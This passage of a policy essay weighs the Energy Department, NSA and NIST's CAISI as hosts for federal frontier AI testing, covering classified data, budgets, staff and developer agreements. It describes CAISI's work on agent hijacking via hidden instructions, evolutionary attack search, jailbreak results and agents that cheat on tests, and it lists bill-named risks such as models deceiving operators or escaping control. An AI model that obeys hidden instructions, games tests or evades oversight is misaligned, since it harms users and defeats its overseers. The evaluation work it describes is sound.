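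Energy's laboratories can still be useful in biological tests. OpenAI worked with Los Alamos and its "wet labs", where scientists handle real biological and chemical materials, to assess whether advanced models could help create bioweapons, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*. But the laboratories are useful here because of their skills, which have little to do with Restricted Data, so another institution with good biologists could do similar work.

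Chemical weapons are a similar case. Much has been published about the older nerve agents, and CAISI helped Scale AI write hundreds of chemistry questions for DualChem without using nuclear secrets. If a test needs classified knowledge, for example about newer agents or how well protective equipment works against them, the Army's chemical defense laboratories and the intelligence agencies are more likely than Energy to have it.

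Testers can do the most without secret information when they test hacking, because they can see whether an attack worked. When Anthropic gave partners early access to its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found in its Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The companies could check these findings against their own software. Secret information matters more for judging how dangerous an ability is, since that can depend on what foreign hackers can already do and which flaws they know about. The NSA is the main holder of that knowledge, which fits its role under Executive Order 14409.

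Energy has a program that tests AI models for cybersecurity. In April 2026, the department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where utilities, grid operators and their suppliers can upload a model and attack it. The testbed measures how easily someone can manipulate a model or make it leak information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Grid operators need that information before they trust a model, but it doesn't show whether the model could break into the grid.

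So Energy holds the secrets needed to test AI models for nuclear weapons risks, but mostly lacks those needed for other risks. Other agencies also hold nuclear secrets. The Defense Department has a share, and the notes to the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* include executive orders on the communication of Restricted Data by the State Department and on programs involving the CIA.

The claim that a tester shouldn't have to rely on another agency's secrets makes some practical sense, because that agency can refuse to share them, delay or attach conditions. Clearing a new evaluator can take months, far longer than the 30 days of early access that the June order allows. But the same rule would disqualify Energy from leading on hacking, where it would need secrets from the NSA. Applied consistently, the rule gives each kind of test to a different agency.

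Energy's supporters can answer that nuclear secrets are harder to share between agencies than other secrets. Restricted Data have their own statute and clearances, so it might make sense for Energy to lead and for other agencies' secrets to be brought to it. Employees with a Q clearance have already passed an investigation as thorough as the one for Top Secret, and Energy has its own intelligence office that works with the rest of the intelligence community. This is a better argument than a general rule against relying on another agency's secrets. But it still assumes that the lead agency needs the secrets themselves, when the conclusions of someone who has them might be enough.

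### Energy's own claim and the two bills

David Turk, then the deputy energy secretary, told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee in September 2023 that his department could play an "incredibly important role", including by developing ways to assess and red-team AI models. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* reported his testimony and that of Rick Stevens, a computing director at Argonne National Laboratory. Stevens said more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China. He argued that people couldn't evaluate so many by hand, so the country would need supercomputers and other AI systems to do it.

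As Nextgov reported their arguments, Turk and Stevens talked mostly about computing and research, and neither relied on nuclear secrets. Turk also reminded the senators that the laboratories work for "all the other agencies", and that many of these already had programs in biodefense and biotechnology. He meant this as a point in the department's favor, and it is one, but it also means that another agency could lead the testing and hire the laboratories.

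The following July, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024). Its findings give the reasons for choosing Energy that other proposals tend to leave out, including decades of work on advanced computing, large classified and unclassified scientific datasets, and NNSA's data on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons, which the bill describes as the foremost in the world. Most of these reasons concern building AI. The sponsors called the datasets a unique asset for developing frontier models, and testing was one part of a much larger research program, for which the bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year.

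One part of the bill would have had the Secretary of Energy run a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems. The first risks listed were a model's ability to generate information "at a given classification level" and to help produce nuclear weapons information, followed by chemical and biological threats, malware, deception of human operators and autonomous action against human intentions. The Secretary would have had to consult the heads of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, national intelligence and the NSA, so even under a bill written for Energy, the department would have drawn on other agencies' knowledge. The program would not have given the Secretary power to make companies submit their models. The bill died when that Congress ended.

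Tanya Das of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, supported the bill. Her report, *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024), makes a broad case for the department's role in AI. It mentions a center for AI security research that the department opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2023 to study risks in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear nonproliferation. But most of its recommendations concern other work, such as making data centers more efficient, meeting electricity demand, supporting long-term research and training AI workers. Das also wants the department to keep helping other agencies with AI. Someone could accept nearly all of these recommendations without wanting the department to lead the testing of frontier models.

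Unlike the earlier bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025 would give the Secretary of Energy strong powers over developers but does not explain why the Secretary should have them. Energy would have 90 days to set up a program of "standardized and classified testing". The program's red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and outside experts would carry out classified assessments where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found in its system. Energy would also work out how to contain dangerous systems and advise Congress on artificial superintelligence, including whether the government might need to nationalize its development.

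The sponsors have said little in public about why they chose Energy. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* reports that their launch memo and statements stress national security, civil liberties and jobs. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that Blumenthal said the bill would put "a federal entity" on the lookout, a phrase that could describe almost any agency. One plausible reason is the bill's requirement for classified testing, since Energy has run classified laboratories for decades. But the text on file with the US Congress does not contain the word "nuclear" or mention NNSA or the national laboratories.

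The dangers that the bill does list give little support to the argument from secrets. They include a model that escapes human control, hides its abilities, threatens critical infrastructure, or badly erodes civil liberties, competition or the labor market. An evaluator could study most of these without a Q clearance. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The hacking is a good reason to make testing compulsory, but it supports giving the job to the NSA or CISA more than to the Department of Energy.

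The bill also leaves open whether Energy would keep the job. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Secretary's plan for permanent oversight would have to cover any necessary changes, such as a new office in an existing agency or a new agency. Hawley and Blumenthal may have wanted to start testing in a department that already handles secrets and choose a permanent home for it later. That would be reasonable, though a program is hard to move once it has staff, secure rooms and contracts.

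### Letting NNSA test only the nuclear part

NNSA could run the nuclear tests while another agency leads the rest. The lead agency would arrange access to the model, and NNSA would question it in a secure facility, with graders who know the right answers. NNSA would keep the Restricted Data where they are and send the lead agency a conclusion its staff could read, for example that the model gives no significant help beyond public sources, or that it gives too much help on certain general topics, which the developer should block.

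Something close to this happened in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed separate agreements with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, for national security testing before release while NNSA was testing Claude. The classifier project also shows that NNSA can turn secret knowledge into something that engineers without clearances can use. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that NIST lead model testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI together, each contributing its own expertise.

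The main weakness of this arrangement is that the lead agency would have to accept a conclusion it couldn't check. If NNSA's graders asked poor questions, CAISI might not notice. Putting Energy in charge would only partly solve this, because the Secretary's staff could review the work but most of Congress, the company and the public still couldn't. A second team with Q clearances, perhaps from a different national laboratory, could repeat some of the tests under either arrangement.

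NNSA might also treat requests from another agency as a low priority. Its administrator wrote in War on the Rocks that his foremost responsibility is to speed up the modernization of the nuclear stockpile, and weapons scientists may not set that work aside to test a model for CAISI on short notice. Congress could require NNSA to finish testing a model for nuclear risks within a fixed time and fund that testing. Energy's leadership could also make testing a priority if the department ran the whole program, but testing would still compete with weapons work.

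Some dangers also involve more than one specialty. An AI agent might break into a company's network to steal the design of equipment for enriching uranium, and separate tests of hacking and nuclear knowledge could both miss how the two abilities work together. NNSA and the NSA would need to test such a model jointly, whichever agency was in charge. Restricted Data give Energy a strong claim to the nuclear part of that work, but a claim to lead on pathogens, chemicals and hacking as well has to rest on the people and computers at its laboratories, which is what Turk and Stevens mostly talked about in 2023.

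## Staff, computers and money at the national laboratories and at NIST

The Department of Energy has a much larger budget than NIST. The Senate's draft spending bills for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, would give Energy $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. NIST would get $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models, had about $15 million in fiscal 2026.

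These totals are a poor guide to which agency could test a model next month. A tester needs skilled evaluators, computers secure enough to hold a company's model, and funding that continues every year. An agency can have plenty of one and little of another. A laboratory with an enormous supercomputer may have few people who know how to get a model to show its full hacking ability, and a team of excellent evaluators can break up when a temporary grant runs out.

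### What NIST's $1.85 billion pays for

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations cited these figures in a letter asking House appropriators for more funding.

Much of the $1.85 billion does not go to NIST's own scientists. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $663 million in earmarks, which are projects that members of Congress chose themselves. Without earmarks, NIST's budget was $1.18 billion, barely more than the year before, and funding for its laboratory programs fell slightly to $844 million. CAISI's $10 million is a little over 1 percent of that laboratory funding.

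The spending agreement also sets a minimum for NIST's AI work ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for CAISI ("up to" $10 million), according to Federal Budget IQ.

The other $5 million a year came from a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for technology projects, lent CAISI $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The loan was only for tools and tests to assess models' dangerous capabilities and help federal agencies adopt AI securely. CAISI's regular appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

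The loan period ended just as the fiscal 2027 budget stalled. Congress had passed none of the regular spending bills when the year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law keeps the government open until December 11, and Neenan (2026), in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, reported that Congress might need another. Stopgaps generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so unless some of the loan is left over, CAISI is probably running on closer to $10 million a year than $15 million.

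The White House's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal, though IFP puts the requested figure at $27 million. The same request would cut laboratory programs at NIST, which houses CAISI, by about $115 million, and the House Appropriations Committee's version would cut them by slightly more. The Senate committee's summary of its bill includes no separate figure for CAISI.

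### Why a House bill stopped at $20 million

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032. An authorization permits a program and may cap its funds, but it doesn't provide the money. To double CAISI's $10 million, Congress would have to pass a separate appropriation, which the bill doesn't require.

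Obernolte thought his own bill's figure was too low. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year when the House Science Committee took up the bill in June 2026, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer gives another reason. Under a House procedural rule, a bill can't authorize more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling was $20 million.

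The two explanations are compatible. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but didn't want to authorize the money in a way that could "undermine future progress on the bill". He and Obernolte promised to settle the amount later. The $20 million therefore reflects a rule about what the bill could contain, so it isn't evidence that anyone had calculated what CAISI needs.

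According to the House Science Committee's record, members gave CAISI additional work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on trends in AI systems that do AI research. Sponsors withdrew three other amendments, on the $100 million, on paying back loans and on hiring enough technical experts. The committee then approved the bill 29 to 0. In July Obernolte said he still expected the real need to be "closer to $100 million a year".

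### Who can hire the evaluators

CAISI's budget puts a rough limit on its staff. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. That includes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and other costs such as benefits and administration. If CAISI bought no computing and hired no contractors, $15 million would pay for about 43 such employees and $10 million would pay for 28. CAISI could employ more people if many of them earn less than that salary. It can also use people it doesn't employ, such as the guest researchers mentioned in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

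More money would help with hiring only up to a point, because AI companies pay the same people far more than the government does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the answer was to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a few years of public service before they return to industry. That could work well for junior engineers. It is riskier to rely on short-term staff to design a long series of tests, since their replacements have to learn why each test was built as it was.

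In March, NIST (2026) asked its outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. Senior researchers would need salaries above the ordinary federal limit, which NIST can offer under special pay rules. Obernolte's bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

CAISI has few people, but many in Washington think its technical staff are among the best in the government, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

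Energy's national laboratories have two advantages in hiring. They already employ thousands of scientists, many with security clearances, and most of their staff are not on the federal pay scale because contractors run nearly all of the laboratories. But the laboratories' headcount is a poor measure of how many evaluators Energy has. A weapons physicist may have no practice in testing a model's hacking ability, which requires reading long records of what the model tried and noticing when it is stuck for a trivial reason. Some laboratory scientists can surely do this, and others could learn, but most are already paid to do other work. The laboratories would also have to compete with AI companies for specialists, just as CAISI does.

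### Supercomputers, the Genesis Mission and Mjölnir

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A secure cluster for evaluating frontier models might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Meta trained one of its largest Llama models on 16,000 chips, and the memo puts xAI's Colossus cluster at 200,000.

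Energy has much more computing than testing would need. Its largest machines each contain tens of thousands of processors. Two of them, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, are for open science, and researchers compete for time on them. A third, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, is mainly for NNSA's classified simulations of nuclear weapons. A few hundred processors would be a small share of any of these machines, but giving them to testers would still take time from other users.

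The machines may not suit every model either. Frontier and El Capitan use AMD processors and Aurora uses Intel ones, so a company that runs its model on other hardware might have to adapt it first. Los Alamos has run OpenAI's models for weapons research on Venado, a classified machine. An evaluator could test a model there too, if NNSA made time available and the company agreed.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can build AI models for science and speed up experiments. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government pledged the money in July 2026, even though total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Whatever share goes to Genesis, the money is for doing research with AI,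 which is different from examining frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

Genesis could still make testing easier. Engineers who have installed a company's model on a classified machine have already solved problems that a tester would face, such as how to move the model safely and who may use it. But a team working on better battery materials wouldn't learn from that work how much a model would help a novice make a nerve agent. Energy would need to hire or train people to find that out, and give them a separate budget.

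The Mjölnir testbed at Lawrence Livermore is closer to what a model tester needs. It compares models under attack so that a utility can see which one best resists manipulation and by how much, according to FedScoop. Users have to upload the model, which is simple when anyone can download it. A utility that subscribes to a frontier model has no copy to upload, so the developer would have to supply one. Mjölnir's methods could help frontier testers check safeguards, but not measure a model's own hacking ability.

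Security is the harder requirement. Some tests need the model's weights, and whoever holds the weights could become a target for foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists' memo therefore calls for a core facility that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by hostile states. It cites Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that considers existing data centers and AI laboratories too insecure for the most powerful future systems. Energy's classified sites may be the closest the civilian government has to such a facility, although guarding weapon designs doesn't prove that they could protect a model that many evaluators need to use. NIST is much further from having one. The memo mentions reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling", and the 2027 budget request includes money for roof repairs.

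Many hacking and chemistry tests don't require such a facility, because a company can keep a model on its own servers and give CAISI access to a version with reduced safeguards. The secure facility matters when evaluators need the weights or when the test questions are secret, as they are in nuclear weapons work.

### What a full program would cost

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI in 2026. Both were based on the jobs the administration had given CAISI, mostly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Federation's memo proposes a much stronger center, still in Commerce, with its own secure computing and a direct line to the president in emergencies. The table compares each plan with CAISI's $15 million.

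| Plan | Cost | What it would buy | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited center | $26 million a year | Core tests of new American and foreign models, baseline standards, little contact with industry or other countries | $11 million |
| IFP, equipped center | $84 million a year | Broader and more frequent tests, work with the intelligence agencies, a larger part in standards | $69 million |
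| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff, a highly secure computing facility, research and emergency assessments | $52–140 million, plus the setup cost |

If CAISI's funding has dropped back to $10 million, each yearly shortfall is $5 million larger.

IFP's $84 million plan budgets $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running the tests and following the state of AI. The total, $38.3 million a year, would pay for roughly 110 people at the plan's cost per person. At the same cost, CAISI could hire only about 43 people even if it spent its entire $15 million on them, and some of them would have to deal with companies, write guidance or manage the office.

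Much of the $84 million is for work other than testing. IFP puts $10.2 million toward sharing findings, international standards and work with industry, and smaller sums toward research partnerships and recruiting programs. Someone who only wants the government to measure dangerous capabilities could reasonably ask for less. The core testing work would still cost more than twice CAISI's current budget, even without counting computers and support staff.

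IFP estimates computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, or a little under $6 million a year, enough to rent a useful amount of computer time. It doesn't budget for a new classified building, and it expects CAISI to develop nuclear, biological and chemical tests with departments that have relevant expertise, such as Energy and Homeland Security.

The Federation's plan costs so much to set up because CAISI would have its own highly secure facility. Even at an assumed $50,000 each, 512 advanced chips would account for only about $26 million of the $155–275 million. Most of the rest would presumably pay for the building, protecting it and developing security that doesn't yet exist. The low end of that range is more than ten times CAISI's entire annual budget of $15 million.

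Neither estimate is precise. A fellow in a six-month, part-time program wrote the Federation's memo, and the top of its yearly range is more than double the bottom. IFP shows its calculations in more detail, but it also advocates for this funding and signed the April letter asking Congress to give NIST more. Both conclude that CAISI needs several times its present budget, and that agreement is more convincing than any exact figure.

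According to Transformer, Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That suggests the British institute's budget is just under $90 million a year. The institute began with £100 million, or about $125 million, according to the Federation's memo. The $90 million figure is a better guide to American needs than the $850 million a year that IFP calculates the United States would spend if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. The larger figure exaggerates the need, because a larger country doesn't have proportionally more models to test, and the two institutes examine many of the same ones. The British budget doesn't independently support IFP's $84 million, though, because IFP checked its estimates against the British institute's staffing.

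### From "Energy is rich" to "Energy should test"

Testing frontier AI models takes people, computers and money, and Energy has more of all three than NIST, which is part of Commerce. That would justify choosing Energy only if its resources were available for testing and Commerce could not get enough of its own.

Energy can't spend most of its money on testing AI models, because federal law requires agencies to spend an appropriation on the purposes for which Congress provided it. Funds for nuclear weapons, cleanup of old weapons sites or the electricity grid can't simply pay the salaries of AI evaluators. The laboratories can use a small share of their budgets for research they choose themselves, and Energy can shift some money within its accounts, often after telling Congress. That money might pay for a pilot project, and may have paid for NNSA's tests of Claude, but a permanent program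 would need its own funding. The sponsors of the 2024 Department of Energy AI Act seem to have accepted this, since they wanted to authorize new money rather than rely on the existing budget.

Congress can give Commerce substantial sums for security work, just as it can Energy, when appropriators think the work is important enough. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would give Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, $414 million, nearly 28 times CAISI's $15 million.

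Energy's larger budget is still a good practical argument for putting the program there. The $84 million in IFP's larger plan is less than 0.2 percent of what the Senate draft would give Energy, but almost 8 percent of what it would give NIST. In a bad year, Energy could fit the program into its budget more easily and would be less likely to take money from its other scientists. This makes Energy a safer source of steady money, provided that its leaders want to keep the program.

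Commerce has some ways to close the $69 million gap without Congress. IFP suggests moving money within NIST's research account, about 70 percent of which it considers flexible. If that share applies to the $844 million left after earmarks, Commerce could shift around $590 million, and closing the gap would take about 12 percent of that. The cut would hurt NIST's other laboratories, especially if Congress also reduces their budgets, and it would conflict with the wording that gives CAISI "up to" $10 million. Commerce also has a fund for nonrecurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund could help buy computers but is poorly suited to salaries, which recur every year.

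Agencies can also buy work from one another. IFP suggests that other departments pay CAISI to run evaluations for them, so Energy could help fund testing without leading it. CAISI could also pay the national laboratories for staff and secure computer time, if Congress gave it enough money.

Staff and secure facilities take longer to put in place than funding. According to the Federation's memo, a center in Commerce would need at least 18 months to reach full strength, and construction of its secure facility would begin only after the first year. Energy already has classified computers and people cleared to use them, which would be a large advantage if the government suddenly needed to examine a dangerous model's weights. Under the memo's plan, CAISI would use Energy's classified facilities within the first six months and build its own later. But a center with $15 million or less would struggle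 to pay for the computer time and enough cleared evaluators to use it.

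## Company cooperation and the case for a standards body in Commerce

Money and classified computers are of little use to a tester who can't get hold of the model. The best argument for testing at NIST is that leading companies already give CAISI their models, sometimes before release and often with the safeguards reduced. The argument has three premises:

1. Good tests need unreleased models and developers who are candid about them.
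2. Companies share more with an agency that can't punish them.
3. NIST is such an agency, and it knows how to measure what AI models can do.

Anyone who accepts all three claims has a good reason to leave the testing at NIST. Unlike the case for Energy, which depended on the tester's knowledge, this one depends on developers' willingness to share information with the tester.

### What the companies agreed to

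The agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 continued under Trump with updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Slides that NIST prepared for its outside advisers in March 2026 list what such an agreement contains. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release, and it shares its results with the company in confidence so that the company can strengthen its safeguards. The company waives its terms of service, which would normally forbid much of an evaluator's work, such as "jailbreaking" a model, or tricking it into answering requests it should refuse. Without the waiver, the company could close an evaluator's account for doing this work.

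The May agreements also allow tests in classified environments, according to NIST's notice. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unavailable to the public. NIST gave no breakdown, so one evaluation could be a day of automated questions or several weeks of attempted break-ins. Companies' willingness to hand over versions without safeguards is better evidence of trust than the number of evaluations, because those versions would be valuable to a criminal.

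Voluntary agreements also leave gaps. Meta was not among the five companies, although its models have also hacked into real systems, Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August 2026).

### Do companies tell more to an agency without power?

Evaluators need a company's candid cooperation only for some tests, mainly those on closed models it hasn't released and on versions without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an evaluator can buy access to a product already on sale. That access is enough to test, for example, how easily a stranger can take over an AI agent that reads its user's email.

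Relying on developers to be candid is risky, however. A developer could give CAISI a weaker version of its model, or fail to mention a set of tools that doubles the model's success at hacking. CAISI's staff might notice, but they would be trying to catch a company whose cooperation they depend on.

Aviation offers a good precedent for the idea that people confide more in someone who can't punish them. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses. Removing names would hide very little in AI testing, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a report on a new model's hacking ability practically identifies the company.

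The Trump administration has moved toward the same idea for security incidents. In November 2026, members of its Super Intelligence Force recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, because they thought the existing standards for punishing companies might discourage them from sharing important information. Only a month earlier, the same group had warned developers to report incidents or face unspecified consequences, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an account of Bloomberg's reporting in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. The change is too recent to show whether limiting liability leads companies to share more.

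Their proposal also suggests that the argument NIST's supporters make is a stronger case for legal protection than for a particular host agency. If fear of punishment keeps companies quiet, Congress could forbid agencies to use what a company tells its testers as evidence against it, and that protection could apply at Energy or the NSA as easily as at NIST.

The main objection to voluntary access is that companies can withdraw it. AP points out that the large developers can limit the access of the private firms that evaluate their models, or drop those evaluations altogether. No law stops them from doing the same to CAISI. A company would be most tempted to do so when its model did alarmingly well at something dangerous, or when a rival was about to release a better one. Representative Gottheimer made a similar argument in November, saying that voluntary tests can't replace national security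 oversight. MeriTalk reports that his bill would require developers to hand over the model itself and information on its training, safety tests and planned release.

Supporters of the agreements can reply that no company would lightly walk away after what Commerce did to Anthropic in June 2026. If so, companies cooperate with CAISI partly because they fear officials outside it, which is nearly the opposite of the second premise. Public praise doesn't show how much of the cooperation comes from fear. Companies and the government congratulated each other on their cooperation that summer, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes a behind-the-scenes scramble that some experts considered avoidable.

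NIST is also closer to agencies with power than the third premise suggests. It can't punish anyone, but what CAISI learns can reach people who can. CAISI leads a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members come from Homeland Security, Energy, the Defense Department, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's March slides, one of the task force's goals is to share findings with national security agencies for use in their own work. The confidentiality promise therefore seems to protect companies mainly from competitors and the public.

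### How CAISI measures

The claim that NIST knows how to measure AI models is easier to check, because CAISI has published its methods as well as its results. In one research project, CAISI studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. CAISI built a copy of an office system like Google Workspace, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether agents would follow the hidden instructions.

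Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks can make it look safer than it is, because real attackers change their methods when one fails. CAISI therefore built a program that searches for better attacks by building on successful attempts, a process modeled on evolution. CAISI then measures how much effort the program needs before an attack works. CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat on tests to raise their scores, and NIST has released draft guidelines on making automated evaluations valid and repeatable.

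This is the kind of work a measurement agency should do. The agency's reports on Chinese models give a better idea of how well the methods work in practice.

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

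The security gaps were much larger. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

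These figures help a business choose a model, but they reveal less about dangerous capabilities. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 96 percent against 8. A test with one common jailbreak measures resistance only to that jailbreak, and a determined attacker would try many. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing. A model that answers every malicious request might still know too little to help a criminal much.

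CAISI also tested how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions, a task that came from the president's AI Action Plan. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the report to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Tests of three models from one company can't show that this is true of all foreign models. The results may be sound, but a reader has to separate them from the political message that came with them.

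CAISI was more careful about comparisons in its later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI warned against comparing these scores directly with those in the DeepSeek report because it had since expanded the set of questions.

### An eight-month lag

The second DeepSeek evaluation is a better example of measurement science. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, so nobody could drop any because of their scores. It ran the model on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, after checking the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. The table gives six of the nine results CAISI (2026) reported.

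| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
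| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

To turn such results into one number per model, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance when its ability is greater. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

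GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. A 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and concluded that V4 was about that far behind.

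That single figure combines very different results. The models were practically equal in competition mathematics, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many hacking puzzles. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, which is reasonable for a general comparison but not for judging danger, because hacking counted for no more than mathematics. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the puzzles. The margin of error, 28 points either way for V4, covers chance variation but not the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

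Outsiders can't fully check the result either. DeepSeek did much worse than the best American model on both PortBench, which is private, and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions have gone to only a few third parties. As with Scale AI's chemistry questions, readers have to trust the tester. The evaluation included no biological or chemical weapons tests, and its hacking puzzles are simpler than breaking into a company's network.

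CAISI made that trust easier by publishing a finding that was unwelcome to an administration that wants American AI to dominate. In 2025 it had announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

Both reports support the claim that NIST can evaluate AI models, but they don't support the claim about cooperation, because CAISI needed no help from DeepSeek to run models that anyone can download. Most of the evaluations that did depend on company trust are confidential, so the public can't judge how much that trust improved them.

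### The White House and CAISI in 2026

CAISI had little protection when the White House intervened in its work. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April 2026 and lost the job after four days. Axios reported that he had been pushed out, and AP later wrote that the government had fired him. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements, but a few days later CAISI quietly deleted the announcement from its website at the White House's request. Sources told Gold that officials had warned the center the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. A June 4 copy of NIST's list of CAISI updates includes the May 1 DeepSeek evaluation but not the agreements.

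The agreements apparently survived, since Gold's industry sources still cited them in August as a reason to work with CAISI. But the White House also told the center to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies, and CAISI can hardly coordinate federal testing without those meetings.

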